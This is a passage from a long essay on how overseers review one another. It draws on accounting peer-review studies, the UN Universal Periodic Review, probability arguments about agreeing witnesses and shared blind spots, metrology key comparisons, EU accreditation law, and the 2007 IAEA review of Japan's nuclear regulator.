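The evidence of leniency is strongest where the firm could influence who reviewed it. Lennox and Pittman examined 907 cases in which a firm had two consecutive reviews. Firms changed their reviewer after 18 of 26 modified or adverse opinions (69 per cent), compared with 283 of 881 other opinions (32 per cent). A reviewer who gave an unfavourable opinion could therefore expect to lose the next assignment.

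A firm might switch reviewers for an innocent reason, such as a breakdown in the working relationship. Lennox and Pittman tested whether switching helped firms by estimating what opinion each firm would have received if it had made the other choice. They found that firms would have received worse opinions, but the evidence was weak (significant only at the 10 per cent level). The evidence that firms avoided strict reviewers is stronger than the evidence that they found lenient ones.

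*Comparing self-regulation and statutory regulation* (Anantharaman, 2012) compares peer reviews of accounting firms with later PCAOB reports on the same firms. The peer reviews tended to be more favourable than the PCAOB reports when firms chose their own reviewers, and also when reviewers probably had earlier relationships with the firms. Reviewers who knew the relevant industry were less likely to be this lenient, and reviewers from the same area as the firm were often harsher than the PCAOB.

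This design has the advantage of comparing each firm with itself. But it treats the PCAOB as the standard, although the two kinds of report measured different things and the PCAOB's verdicts changed over time. Anantharaman found that firms inspected later tended to receive PCAOB reports that were more favourable than their peer reviews. How lenient a peer review appears may therefore depend partly on when the PCAOB inspected the firm.

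In a sample of 880 reviews of one firm by another, Hilary and Lennox also found that nearby reviewers were harsher. They counted two firms as competitors if both were national firms or if they were within a certain distance of each other. With a limit of 50 miles, their estimate implies that a firm that otherwise had a 45 per cent chance of a clean opinion had about a 31 per cent chance when a competitor did the review. With a limit of 150 miles, the figure is about 37 per cent.

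The two studies give different explanations for why neighbouring reviewers are harsher. Hilary and Lennox stress rivalry, since a firm might win clients from a competitor it criticises. If they are right, some of the criticism may be unfair, and reviewers without a commercial interest will be gentler. Anantharaman's further analysis suggests that local reviewers know more about the firm they examine. If that knowledge explains the harshness, a better-informed reviewer will find more faults even if she gains nothing from them.

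After a review, firms sent AICPA a letter in which they could object to the report. Hilary and Lennox read all of these letters and found no objections. They take this as a sign that the reported weaknesses were real, and it does make unfair attacks by rivals less likely. It also suggests a comfortable relationship between reviewers and reviewed firms. By contrast, 86 firms publicly disagreed with PCAOB inspectors who reported weaknesses.

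Who appointed the team may also have mattered. Teams appointed by the AICPA were significantly harsher than those from the firms' own associations, but there were only 14 AICPA teams, and the firms had requested them. Löhlein notes that a 1991 study by Wallace found no relationship between the type of reviewer and the verdict.

About a fifth of the firms also reviewed others, and these firms received markedly better opinions. Hilary and Lennox estimate that a firm with a 45 per cent chance of a clean opinion would have had about a 67 per cent chance if it also worked as a reviewer. Good firms may have been asked to review more often. But reviewers may also have feared retaliation and spared firms that could later review them or their friends. The published figures cannot separate these explanations.

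### What clients learned from the public inspections

Replacing peers with independent inspectors meant that firms could no longer choose their reviewers, but it did not make clients better informed. Lennox and Pittman studied 545 PCAOB reports published from 2005 to 2007 and found no significant link between their contents and the clients a firm gained or lost the next year. The result held when they separated severe weaknesses from mild ones, and when they looked at only the largest firms, whose reports the press had covered.

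They attribute this to what the PCAOB publishes. Its public reports list faults in individual audits but give no overall rating. By law, it keeps criticism of a firm's quality control secret if the firm deals with it within 12 months. Clients had responded most to the overall opinion and the quality control weaknesses in the peer reviews, and the PCAOB left out both.

The finding is less firm than it sounds, because it rests on 396 inspection reports, compared with 1,918 peer review reports. On Lennox and Pittman's logarithmic measure of clients gained and lost, firms with a faultless inspection did better by 0.037 than firms with one weakness. After peer reviews, firms with clean opinions did better by 0.046 than firms with weaknesses in an unmodified opinion. The differences are similar, but only the second is statistically significant, because its sample is larger. Clients may have reacted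 a little to the inspections. Firms lost many clients after a modified or adverse peer review opinion, but inspections had no equivalent effect because the PCAOB gave no such grade.

The inspectors may still have improved audits in ways that clients could not see, because a firm may correct its faults to keep them out of the public report. Lennox and Pittman measured what the public learned, and informing the public is only one purpose of oversight.

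Peer reviews also became less informative to clients after 2004, when they no longer covered listed companies. A modified or adverse opinion then had about a fifth of its earlier effect on a firm's clients. Many firms stopped having peer reviews, and the odds of stopping were about six times as high for a firm whose last review ended in a modified or adverse opinion as for an otherwise similar firm. The bodies that most need review apparently leave first when membership is no longer necessary.

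### States reviewing states

Governments also judge one another in public. In the Universal Periodic Review, which the UN Human Rights Council began in 2008, states examine every UN member's human rights record every four to five years. Any other state may speak and make recommendations. The reviewed state decides which of them to accept, and nobody can punish it for refusing the rest.

All states may take part as reviewers here, so the state under review does not choose them. But each reviewing state decides how severe to be and which subjects to raise. Terman and Byun (2022), in *Punishment and Politicization in the International Human Rights Regime*, found that states tend to confront their adversaries about sensitive matters that threaten a government's hold on power, and to raise safer subjects with their friends.

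Counting recommendations would miss this form of leniency. An ally can appear to be an active reviewer by making several reasonable recommendations about schools or the rights of disabled people, yet never mention political prisoners. When national audit offices agree on the scope of a review in advance, as Indonesia's did, they have a similar opportunity to leave out sensitive subjects.

Leniency towards friends may have a benefit. Terman and Voeten (2018), in *The relational politics of shame*, found that states criticise their strategic partners less harshly, but that governments are more willing to accept criticism from a partner. A mild recommendation that a government accepts could achieve more than a severe one that it dismisses as hostile. However, accepting a recommendation is only a promise to act on it, and a government may find it easy to promise what its friends ask for.

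### Applying the evidence to accreditation bodies and audit offices

None of these studies measured peer evaluation among accreditation bodies or national audit offices. Löhlein's 47 studies all concern American accounting firms. Any estimate of how lenient accreditation bodies or audit offices are with one another is therefore inferred from other institutions, and the effects should not be assumed to be the same size.

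The finding about the choice of reviewer applies most directly to audit offices, which invite their own reviewers. An office that disliked its last report can invite a different reviewer next time, as the accounting firms did. Accreditation bodies can only object to individual evaluators, but a body that regularly objected to strict ones would get some of the same benefit. A regional group could check for this by comparing the past findings of evaluators that bodies reject with those of evaluators they accept.

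Accreditation bodies and national audit offices mostly do not compete with their peers. A national audit office cannot win another country's parliament as a client, and most countries have a single accreditation body. Neighbouring accounting firms may have been strict with each other because they were rivals, an incentive that accreditation bodies and audit offices mostly lack. If local knowledge made the firms strict instead, these bodies could get some of the same benefit by choosing evaluators who know the technical field well, as accreditation rules already require.

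Political ties are a more plausible source of bias among these bodies than commercial ties, because many of them are part of the state or depend on it for money. An audit office might hesitate to embarrass the office of an allied country, and a ministry might want its accreditation body to keep good relations with an important trading partner. But a government has much less to fear from a technical evaluation of how its accreditation body checks laboratories than from a debate about political prisoners, so the bias is probably weaker than in the Universal Periodic Review.

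Accreditation bodies keep their evaluation reports confidential, so a laboratory or foreign regulator cannot choose a body with a clean evaluation over one that barely passed. This removes the market pressure that Hilary and Lennox observed. Audit offices publish more, but that pressure does not apply to them because they have no clients to lose.

Researchers also cannot repeat the American studies because the regional groups keep the necessary data secret: who evaluated whom, how many nonconformities each team found, and which bodies later faced well-founded complaints. The groups could give researchers these data without naming laboratories or accreditation bodies. Researchers could first test whether evaluators find fewer faults in bodies that supply many evaluators, since the accounting firms that reviewed others received such favourable opinions.

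## When agreement among peers is evidence of competence

Even if every reviewer reports exactly what she finds, an outsider who reads three favourable reports on an accreditation body must still decide how much they should raise her confidence in it. That depends on how often each reviewer would have approved a defective body, and on whether the reviewers tend to miss the same defects.

### Unreliable witnesses who agree

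Philosophers have studied this problem with witnesses in place of reviewers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* traces the modern debate to C. I. Lewis, who in 1946 imagined rather unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Lewis thought their agreement could make the story highly probable. A false witness can choose among many stories, so several false witnesses are unlikely to tell the same one.

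*Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* gives the example of a crime with ten equally likely suspects, one of whom is Smith. Suppose that each witness names the culprit one time in five and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. One witness against Smith raises the probability of his guilt from 10 to 20 per cent, two raise it to 36 per cent and three to 56 per cent. If the witnesses named suspects at random, the probability would stay at 10 per cent however many of them named Smith.

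Lewis therefore required each witness to have some initial credibility. Laurence BonJour, who defended coherentism in 1985, argued that independence was enough. Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, generalised Michael Huemer's earlier proof that Lewis was right, provided that independence means conditional independence. Two reports are conditionally independent if, once we know whether the claim is true, learning one doesn't help us predict the other.

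The proof is easiest to follow with odds. Each report multiplies the odds that a claim is true by the ratio of the report's probability if the claim is true to its probability if the claim is false. If the reports are conditionally independent, their ratios can be multiplied together. Useless witnesses each have a ratio of 1, so adding more of them leaves the odds unchanged, but several slightly reliable witnesses, each with a ratio above 1, can together raise the odds considerably.

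Huemer later rejected his own proof because he came to prefer other definitions of independence and of a witness without credibility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the original definitions are much better established. If the original definitions are right, having overseers review one another cannot create trust from nothing, because the reviewers must have some ability to tell good work from bad before their agreement can strengthen trust in them.

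Lewis's argument also depends on there being many possible stories. A peer evaluation usually ends in approval, so two reviewers who never opened the files could easily agree. Agreement on details is stronger evidence. If two teams examine a body separately and both report the same expired calibration certificate at the same laboratory, they are unlikely to have agreed by chance.

The overlap between two such teams' findings can indicate how much they missed. Suppose one team finds ten defects, the other finds eight, and four appear on both lists. The second team has found four of the first team's ten, so it seems to detect about 40 per cent of all defects. Its eight defects would then be 40 per cent of a total of about 20. Together the teams found 14, which leaves about six undiscovered. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking some animals and counting how many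 marked ones turn up in a second catch. The method assumes that the teams search independently, and if some defects are invisible to both, the estimate is too low.

### What three favourable reports are worth

Take an accreditation body that has an 80 per cent chance of being sound before anyone reviews it. To keep the arithmetic simple, sound bodies always pass, and a defective one passes each reviewer with probability 0.4. If the reviewers are independent, a defective body passes all three with probability 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064. The probability that a body with three passes is sound is therefore

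0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.064) = 0.984.

Now suppose that 30 per cent of defective bodies have a defect that every reviewer misses because of a shared blind spot. Each reviewer is as good as before and still passes 40 per cent of defective bodies, so she must miss only one in seven of the other defective bodies (0.3 + 0.7 × 1/7 = 0.4). A defective body now passes all three reviewers with probability 0.302, almost five times as often as with independent reviewers. The probability that the approved body is sound falls to 0.930.

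| Number of passes | Independent reviewers | 30% of defects in a shared blind spot | Reviewers who pass everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| One | 0.909 | 0.909 | 0.800 |
| Two | 0.962 | 0.927 | 0.800 |
| Three | 0.984 | 0.930 | 0.800 |
| Ten | 0.99997 | 0.930 | 0.800 |

The blind spot makes no difference after one pass. It matters from the second reviewer on, because she mostly repeats the first one's mistakes. However many more reviewers of the same kind are added, the probability cannot rise above 0.8/0.86, or about 0.930.

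A reviewer with a different background can raise the probability. Suppose the third reviewer also misses 40 per cent of defects, but her misses are independent of those of the other two. If all three approve, the probability is 0.970. Approval from a fourth reviewer, even an outsider who misses 80 per cent of defects, would raise the probability from 0.930 to 0.943. A circle choosing between another experienced evaluator and a less skilled one from a different field may therefore learn more from the second.

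The share of defects in the blind spot is a made-up number, but a circle with good records could estimate it. About one in 63 bodies with three passes would be defective if reviewers were independent, compared with about one in 14 with the blind spot. If serious defects later came to light in many bodies that had passed several reviews, the reviewers' mistakes were probably not independent. But when evaluations are years apart, a defect might also have arisen after the last one.

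### Why reviewers miss the same defects

The first source of shared blind spots is a common standard. Every team that evaluates an accreditation body applies ISO/IEC 17011, so no evaluator is required to look for a danger that the standard does not cover.

Common training has a similar effect. The workshops for accreditation evaluators promote consistency because a body's result should not depend on which team evaluates it. But if evaluators become consistent by learning to search in the same places, they may all miss the same faults. A regional group could teach its evaluators to grade a given fault equally severely while encouraging them to look for faults in different ways.

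Evaluators also tend to have similar careers, many having worked for years as assessors or managers in accreditation bodies. Someone who has accepted a practice throughout their career is less likely to see it as a defect. The same may be true of the few experienced audit offices that review so many others. A university chemist or an investigator of product accidents would know less about accreditation but would bring different habits.

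Finally, reviewers influence one another directly. Olsson argues that a slight influence of one report on another reduces the value of their agreement but does not eliminate it. He also cites Alvin Goldman's proof that a witness who merely copies another adds nothing. A peer evaluation team falls between these two cases. Its members discuss their findings and sign one report, so ten evaluators provide much less evidence than ten independent verdicts would. Each new team also reads its predecessor's report, which may lead it to overlook what the earlier team ignored. A team could reduce this risk by forming its own view of the files before reading the old report.

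### When unanimity becomes suspicious

In the calculation above, a sound body always passes, so an extra pass never lowers confidence. But real reviewers find something to criticise even in good organisations, so an unbroken run of perfect reports may be a sign that the reviews aren't working.

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, analyse this effect in police line-ups. Drawing on experiments, they assume that a witness picks the suspect 52 per cent of the time if he is guilty and about 13 per cent of the time if he is innocent. In a biased line-up, such as one where the suspect stands out, witnesses pick him 90 per cent of the time whether or not he is guilty.

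If 1 per cent of line-ups are biased and a suspect is as likely to be guilty as innocent beforehand, no number of unanimous witnesses can establish his guilt with 95 per cent certainty. Even if only one line-up in ten thousand is biased, confidence peaks at five witnesses, and ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three. A large group of uncertain witnesses would rarely agree in a fair line-up, so the more witnesses agree, the more likely it is that the line-up was biased. Gunn and colleagues see the same logic in an ancient Jewish rule that acquitted a defendant if all the judges condemned him.

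The same effect occurs in peer evaluation. Suppose a careful team finds no nonconformity in half of sound bodies and a tenth of defective ones, while one circle in twenty produces spotless reports regardless of the facts. With the same prior of 0.8, one spotless report raises the probability that the body is sound to 0.935, and two raise it to 0.951. The probability then falls to 0.930 after three reports, 0.864 after five, and 0.803 after ten, which is close to the prior.

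The figures are invented, but they show why an outsider needs to know how often evaluators find fault. A report with no criticisms is good evidence of competence if it comes from a team that criticises most of the bodies it visits. A foreign regulator cannot check how often evaluators criticise accreditation bodies, because the evaluation reports are confidential.

### Does a more coherent account deserve more trust?

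Evaluators also judge whether a body's records and explanations fit together. Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued in 1994 that fitting together is a poor guide to truth. In Olsson's summary of their example, a detective has good evidence that Mr Dunnit committed a murder, but a credible witness saw him two hundred miles away. The detective then finds evidence that Dunnit has an identical twin and that the witness saw the twin. Her beliefs now fit together better, but they include one more claim, which makes it less likely that all of them are true. *On Behalf of the Coherentist* (Merricks, 1995) quotes Klein and Warfield's conclusion that the more coherent set "is often less likely to be true".

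An accreditation body's file could contain the same pattern. If a calibration certificate is missing, the staff may say they lost it when they changed computer systems. This explanation resolves the inconsistency, but it may be false.

Luc Bovens and Olsson replied that Klein and Warfield had left out the detective's evidence that the twin existed. Once the calculation includes that evidence, the larger and more coherent set can be more probable. For an evaluator, the staff's explanation therefore deserves only as much weight as the evidence for it warrants. A migration log or a copy of the calibration firm's certificate would support the explanation, but a second manager repeating what the first had said would not.

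A harder objection comes from *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, in which Bovens and Hartmann show that no ranking by coherence can guarantee that more coherent information deserves more belief, other things being equal, even when the sources are independent and partly reliable. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's outline of their argument, they compare two sets of three statements. One set is more likely to be true when the sources are less reliable, and the other when they are more reliable. Whichever set a measure ranks as more coherent, the other is more likely to be true at some level of reliability. Olsson later proved a similar result in a different way.

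Agreement still has some value despite both results. Computer simulations by Staffan Angere suggest that, on almost all the established measures of coherence, greater coherence usually goes with greater probability. Incoherence is also a useful warning, because two contradictory reports are a good reason to look again. But an outsider with only the reports could not reliably rank accreditation bodies by how well the reports fit together. She would also need to know how reliable the reviewers are, which she cannot learn from their agreement alone.

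### Measuring the same object

National metrology institutes, which keep each country's standards for quantities such as mass and length, test one another more directly by measuring the same object and comparing the results. Under a 1999 arrangement drawn up by the International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM), they accept one another's calibration certificates based partly on these joint tests. *The essential points of the BIPM Mutual Recognition Arrangement (MRA)*, published by the Irish standards authority NSAI, lists the arrangement's aims as establishing how far national standards agree, recognising certificates, and giving trade agreements a secure technical basis.

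According to *Revised CIPM MRA documents* (2021), from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), institutes from 38 states and two international organisations signed the CIPM MRA at the start. By the end of 2025, the BIPM's database held 1,259 "key comparisons", which are joint tests of the main techniques in a field, and 26,157 peer-reviewed statements of what individual institutes can measure and how accurately (BIPM figures). Metrologists therefore also use peer review, but a joint test can contradict the reviewers.

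BIPM's *Measurement comparisons in the CIPM MRA* (2021) sets out how a key comparison works. One institute, the pilot, writes the protocol and often sends an object such as a weight from one participant to the next. The protocol covers how to handle the object and report the result, but it need not specify how participants realise their own standards. This freedom helps keep their results independent, because a common procedure could give every institute the same error.

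Each participant sends the pilot a value and an estimate of its uncertainty. If a result looks odd, the pilot asks the institute to check its arithmetic but does not reveal the size or direction of the anomaly, so the institute cannot adjust its figure towards the others'. If the institute finds no numerical error, the result stands. It can withdraw a bad result only if the cause lies outside its own performance, such as a fault in the circulated object. The final report names every institute beside its result.

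If a poor result conflicts with a capability the institute has declared, the regional organisation has 90 days to present a plan to correct the problem. If the problem remains six months after its discovery, the organisation must ask for that capability to be greyed out in the public database.

Regional comparisons can also reveal errors shared across a region. BIPM recommends that at least two institutes from the global comparison also take part in the regional one, so that the regional results can be linked to the global reference value. If the other institutes in the region all made the same mistake, their results would disagree with those of the linking institutes. The teams that evaluate regional groups of accreditation bodies can watch evaluations, but they have no comparable number to measure how far a region's verdicts differ from other regions'.

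### What three results can reveal

Each key comparison needs a reference value. The BIPM guidelines let the participants and the responsible committee choose the method, and a common choice is the weighted mean, which gives more weight to more precise results. If institute i reports the value x_i with standard uncertainty u_i, the reference value and its uncertainty are

x_ref = Σ(x_i/u_i²) / Σ(1/u_i²) and u_ref = 1/√Σ(1/u_i²).

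Each institute's "degree of equivalence" consists of its deviation from the reference value, d_i = x_i − x_ref, and the expanded uncertainty of that deviation, which covers about 95 per cent of likely errors. For independent results that all contribute to the mean, the expanded uncertainty is

U_i = 2√(u_i² − u_ref²).

The minus sign appears because the institute's own result is part of the mean and pulls it in the same direction.

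Suppose three institutes measure a 10-gram weight and report 10.00, 10.01 and 10.06 grams, each with a standard uncertainty of 0.02. The reference value is 10.023, with an uncertainty of 0.012.

| Institute | Result | Deviation | Expanded uncertainty | Consistent with the reference value? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.00 | −0.023 | 0.033 | Yes |
| B | 10.01 | −0.013 | 0.033 | Yes |
| C | 10.06 | +0.037 | 0.033 | No |

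C stands out only slightly. If all three institutes had stated their uncertainties correctly, results at least this scattered would still occur about 7.5 per cent of the time. The result is a reason to investigate C, but it doesn't prove a fault. C may be the only one that is right, because A and B might use the same flawed method. A BIPM document on the guidelines notes that, in exceptional cases, the arrangement allows institutes to compare each pair of results directly instead of using a reference value. Here C would differ significantly from A but not from B.

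An institute can also avoid standing out by claiming a large uncertainty. If C had claimed 0.10 instead of 0.02, its result would have been unremarkable, but it would have had only one twenty-fifth of the weight of A or B, and C would have had to offer its customers less precise calibrations. An institute that claims too much precision is more likely to stand out. Institutes therefore have a reason to state their uncertainty honestly, which a reviewer who writes only "pass" doesn't have.

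If a common error added 0.5 to all three results, they would become 10.50, 10.51 and 10.56, and the reference value would become 10.523. All three institutes would be badly wrong, but the table would show the same deviations and uncertainties as before, because the common error cancels when we subtract the mean. BIPM treats the reference value of a key comparison as a close approximation of the true value, but the three results could not confirm that.

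### How the kilogram experiments exposed an error

When several measurements share an error, measuring the same thing by a method without that error can reveal it. The kilogram, for example, was once defined as the mass of the International Prototype, a metal cylinder kept near Paris. If the cylinder's mass had slowly changed, standards calibrated against it would have carried the same shift, and comparing them with one another would not have revealed it.

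Since 20 May 2019, a fixed value of the Planck constant has defined the kilogram (BIPM, 2025). Laboratories can realise this definition in two very different ways. A Kibble balance compares an object's weight with an electromagnetic force. The X-ray crystal density method calculates the number of atoms in a silicon sphere from its volume and the spacing of its atoms. The two methods share few sources of error, so their agreement would be strong evidence that both are right.

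According to BIPM, the committee responsible for mass decided in 2017 that the experiments used to realize the kilogram disagreed enough to make an agreed "consensus value" necessary. Since the experiments should all have led to the same kilogram, at least one probably contained an error that its operators had not found or fully allowed for, but the discrepancy did not show where the error was.

Ten institutes took part in the third comparison under the new definition of the kilogram. Six used Kibble balances, one used a related device called a joule balance, and three used silicon spheres (BIPM). If all Kibble balances had the same flaw, the six institutes using them could agree and still be wrong. Comparing their results with those from the spheres would then reveal a gap between the methods, which adding more Kibble balances could not do.

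The consensus value for 2026 is a simple average of the reference values from the last three comparisons. NIST, the American metrology institute, gives it as 1 kilogram minus 12 micrograms relative to the old prototype, with a standard uncertainty of 20 micrograms. The difference is smaller than the uncertainty, so it is not evidence that measurements based on the prototype were all wrong. Any shift common to them was probably less than about 50 micrograms, or five parts in a hundred million, a limit that comparisons among copies of the prototype could never have set.

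The consensus value also keeps mass measurements consistent between countries until the experiments agree better. This consistency is useful for trade even if the average is slightly wrong, but it comes from countries agreeing to use the same value, so it gives no extra reason to think that the value is true.

### Joint tests for laboratories and their overseers

Ordinary laboratories take similar tests, called proficiency tests. An organiser sends the same material to many laboratories and scores each by how far its result lies from an assigned value. ISO/IEC 17025 requires accredited laboratories to compare their results with those of other laboratories where a suitable exercise exists.

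Whether such a test can reveal a shared error depends on where the assigned value comes from. Suppose ten laboratories test a paint that contains 120 parts per million of lead, against a legal limit of 90. Nine use a method that dissolves only two-thirds of the lead and report about 80. The tenth dissolves all of it and reports 120. If the organiser takes the typical result as the assigned value, the nine get good scores and the only correct laboratory gets a bad one. If the organiser made the paint with a weighed amount of lead and uses that amount as the assigned value, the nine get bad scores.

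Even a sample with a known amount of lead is an imperfect test. Lead the organiser adds may dissolve more easily than lead in factory paint, so a laboratory could do well in the exercise and still underestimate the lead in toys. Laboratories may also take special care with a sample they know to be a test, which an organiser can prevent by sending it under an ordinary customer's name.

These exercises test laboratories, not the accreditation bodies that assess them. A joint test of accreditation bodies would have to compare their judgements. For example, four bodies could separately examine the same laboratory records, in which an organiser had planted 20 defects. If each body missed 40 per cent of the defects and their mistakes were independent, on average about half a defect would escape all four. If 30 per cent of the defects lay in a shared blind spot, about six would escape all four.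 The exercise would therefore directly measure shared blind spots, which favourable reports cannot reveal. Audit offices could do the same with a set of accounts.

An organiser can plant only the kinds of defect she knows about, so failures that other people discovered would be better test material, such as a toy that poisoned a child after an accredited laboratory had passed it, or a fraud exposed in court. The organiser could remove the names and the outcome, and ask each body to review the records as they stood before anyone discovered the failure. If all of them approved the file, the test would have revealed a shared blind spot that none of them could have described in advance.

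## What gives a finding force, and who stands outside the circle

When peers suspend or expel an accreditation body, the penalty hurts only if officials reject its certificates or its clients leave. Both depend on laws, budgets and markets that the peers do not control.

### A European law that relies on peers

European Union law gives the peers' verdict its force. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 765/2008* (2008) requires each member state to appoint a single accreditation body, which exercises public authority even if it is a private organisation. The body must also belong to EA, the European group of accreditation bodies.

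Article 10 makes peer evaluation compulsory. EA organises the evaluations, and each member state must make sure its accreditation body undergoes them regularly. Stakeholders may help supervise the system as a whole but may not take part in individual evaluations.

Under Article 11, a body that passes is presumed to meet the Regulation's requirements, such as independence and enough competent staff. National authorities must then accept its accreditation certificates, and the reports and certificates of the laboratories and certifiers it has accredited. An official in one country therefore can't reject a toy's lead test merely because she distrusts the assessors in another. Separate EU rules on market surveillance still let her act against a toy that turns out to be dangerous.

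A body that does not pass loses this protection and may also lose business. Accreditation bodies in the EU may not compete with one another, and a laboratory normally has to apply to the one in its own country. Article 7 lifts this restriction if the home body has not passed an evaluation for the relevant activity. A toy-testing laboratory could then apply to a body abroad and pay its fees there.

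Other articles deal with publicity and political control. EA must publish the outcome of each evaluation, though not necessarily the full report, and send it to the member states and the European Commission. Article 12 also requires each accreditation body to regularly publish information about its own results. Article 13 lets the Commission ask EA to draw up evaluation criteria. Under Article 14, the Commission recognises one organisation at a time to run the evaluations, and either side can end their agreement with notice and without giving a reason.

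Britain kept compulsory evaluation after leaving the EU but gave a minister more control over it. Under its *Amendment of Regulation (EC) No 765/2008*, as first made, an accreditation body from another country evaluates the British one, and the Secretary of State must approve the evaluator. The British body must publish a report of the results, which is more openness than accreditation bodies usually accept, although it reports the results itself.

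### The "last level of control"

The European Commission's *Blue Guide* (2022), a handbook on EU product rules, describes accreditation as "the last level of control" in the system that checks products. The Commission gives this as the reason that accreditation must be non-profit and that accreditation bodies may not compete, sell advice or own shares in the laboratories they assess. If they competed for clients, a lenient body could win business from a strict one, and no later check would routinely correct the resulting errors.

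Under the Regulation, the member states and the Commission provide oversight from outside the circle of accreditation bodies. Each member state must monitor its own body, ensure that its failings are corrected, and inform the Commission. The Commission, together with the member states, oversees the rules and functioning of peer evaluation.

Both outsiders depend heavily on what the peers tell them. Member states must take "the utmost account" of the peer evaluations when they monitor their accreditation bodies. According to the *Blue Guide*, EA has the closest oversight of how accreditation works in practice. The European Commission's *Report on the implementation of Regulation (EC) No 765/2008* (2022) takes its figures on evaluations from EA's own annual reports:

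| Year | Evaluations | Non-conformities | Concerns | Both, per evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 18 | 116 | 185 | 16.7 |
| 2018 | 18 | 84 | 139 | 12.4 |
| 2019 | 16 | 71 | 170 | 15.1 |
| 2020 | 7 | 62 | 94 | 22.3 |
| 2021 | 25 | 239 | – | 9.6 |

A "concern" was a suspected non-conformity. EA merged concerns and non-conformities into one category after 2020 and also caught up on evaluations the pandemic had delayed, so the jump in non-conformities in 2021 does not mean accreditation bodies got worse. Over the five years, evaluators recorded 1,160 faults and suspected faults in 84 evaluations, an average of about 14 per evaluation, and spent about 66 working days on each.

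These evaluators evidently find fault, so their approval is more informative than it would be if every report were spotless. The European Commission concludes that the system has ensured a high level of competence, but the totals cannot show this because they leave out how serious the faults were and how many the evaluators missed.

The Commission has some financial influence over EA, since its grant of 722,900 euros a year covered about 46 per cent of EA's 2022 budget. Its power to end the agreement is a less credible threat, because every national accreditation body must belong to the recognised organisation and EA has no obvious replacement.

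Member states also rely more on accreditation than they used to. When an EU law requires an outside body to check a product, member states choose which bodies may do so and notify the Commission. About half of these notifications rested on accreditation in 2009, compared with 83 per cent in 2022. The European Commission sees this as a sign of businesses' confidence in accreditation. But a member state that chooses an unaccredited body must send the Commission and the other member states documentary evidence of its competence, so member states may be relying on accreditation because it is less work.

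### Parliaments, budgets and the press

A peer review's conclusions do not bind a national audit office, so any pressure to follow them has to come from elsewhere. Parliament is the obvious source because it is the main reader of the office's audits. Its members do not need to understand sampling methods to ask why the office has ignored the same recommendation for five years. But they may not want to ask if the office is their best ally against the government, and they may ask for the wrong reasons if the governing party controls parliament and resents the office.

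Control of the budget is a stronger but more dangerous way to enforce a finding. A finance ministry could withhold money until the audit office improved, but it could also do so to punish an embarrassing audit. Most of the offices in INTOSAI's independence reviews already faced this danger. It would be safer to give this power to a parliamentary committee that includes the opposition.

Journalists can act without any formal role. In Britain, press reports in 2007 about the travel costs of the head of the National Audit Office led to a review of the office's governance. The Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011 then gave the office a board and limited its head to a single ten-year term. Reporters could understand travel bills, but they would have found it much harder to judge the quality of the office's audits, which foreign auditors are better able to assess.

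### The 2007 mission to Japan's nuclear regulator

In June 2007 ten experts from nine countries spent six days reviewing the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), which regulated Japan's nuclear power plants. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) organised the mission at Japan's request, and the head of the French regulator led it. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007) describes such reviews as "neither an inspection nor an audit" but a way for regulators to learn from one another. The team studied NISA's self-assessment, interviewed its staff and watched one of its inspections.

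NISA was part of an agency responsible for energy supply, inside a ministry that promoted nuclear power. IAEA standards required a regulator to be "effectively independent" of those who promote nuclear technology or run the plants. The team concluded that NISA was effectively independent of the energy agency, and noted that the law told the minister to put safety first. It suggested only that legislation could reflect this independence "more clearly in future".

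The team was firmer about the Nuclear Safety Commission, which rechecked NISA's licensing work and wrote the guides that NISA applied. It said the responsibilities of Japan's nuclear bodies seemed "intertwined" and recommended clarifying the roles of NISA and the Commission. It also praised Japan for continually updating its laws and institutions after incidents.

After each of several nuclear safety failures, Japan added an overseer or enlarged an existing one. The IAEA's *Historical Development of the Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Nuclear Safety* traces these changes. Japan created the Safety Commission in 1978, after a radiation incident aboard a nuclear-powered ship. In 1999 an accident at a fuel plant in Tokaimura killed two workers, and the government increased the Commission's staff from 20 to 92. NISA followed in 2001, and about 35 per cent of its first 260 employees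 came from the agency that had failed to inspect the Tokaimura plant effectively. When it emerged that TEPCO, the Tokyo electricity company, had falsified safety records, Japan set up another organisation, which took over some of the inspections in 2003.

Japan appears to have done little about parts of the 2007 review. The Atomic Energy Society of Japan said that the review was limited in scope and that the government had not yet asked the IAEA for the follow-up visit. A Japanese regulator says in the Associated Press's *IAEA: Japan nuclear regulation should improve skills, law* (2016) that the 2007 team also raised a problem with inspections and that Japan never took action.

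Voluntary advice can work when the person in charge wants it. The Atomic Energy Society of Japan contrasts NISA with Sweden's nuclear regulator. After an incident at the Barsebäck plant that did not become a disaster, the Swedish regulator's director accepted that its safety review had been inadequate. The regulator then had outsiders assess its ability to carry out such reviews, and acted on their advice.

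In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami struck TEPCO's Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. The government's Investigation Committee found in its *Wrap-up and Recommendations* that both TEPCO and NISA had prepared insufficiently for tsunamis and severe accidents. Parliament chartered its own inquiry, which NAIIC (2012) calls the first independent commission chartered by a Japanese parliament. Its ten members held 900 hours of hearings. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*, they concluded that NISA's relationship with TEPCO amounted to "regulatory capture", meaning the regulator served the company it was supposed to control.

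This does not directly contradict the foreign reviewers, who had found only that NISA was independent of the energy agency. But the IAEA's standard also covered independence from TEPCO, and the reviewers did not report the more damaging problem. They may have had too little time to discover it, and may also have been reluctant to accuse their hosts in a review meant for mutual learning.

The IAEA's 2007 team judged NISA independent enough and proposed clearer legislation, but later accounts made its advice sound stronger. The Japan Times' *Time to give nuke watchdog teeth* (2011) reports that the IAEA called for regulatory independence after the accident and had given Japan "the same advice in 2007". None of the team's five high-priority recommendations and suggestions concerned tsunamis, so even a government that followed all five might have been unprepared in 2011.

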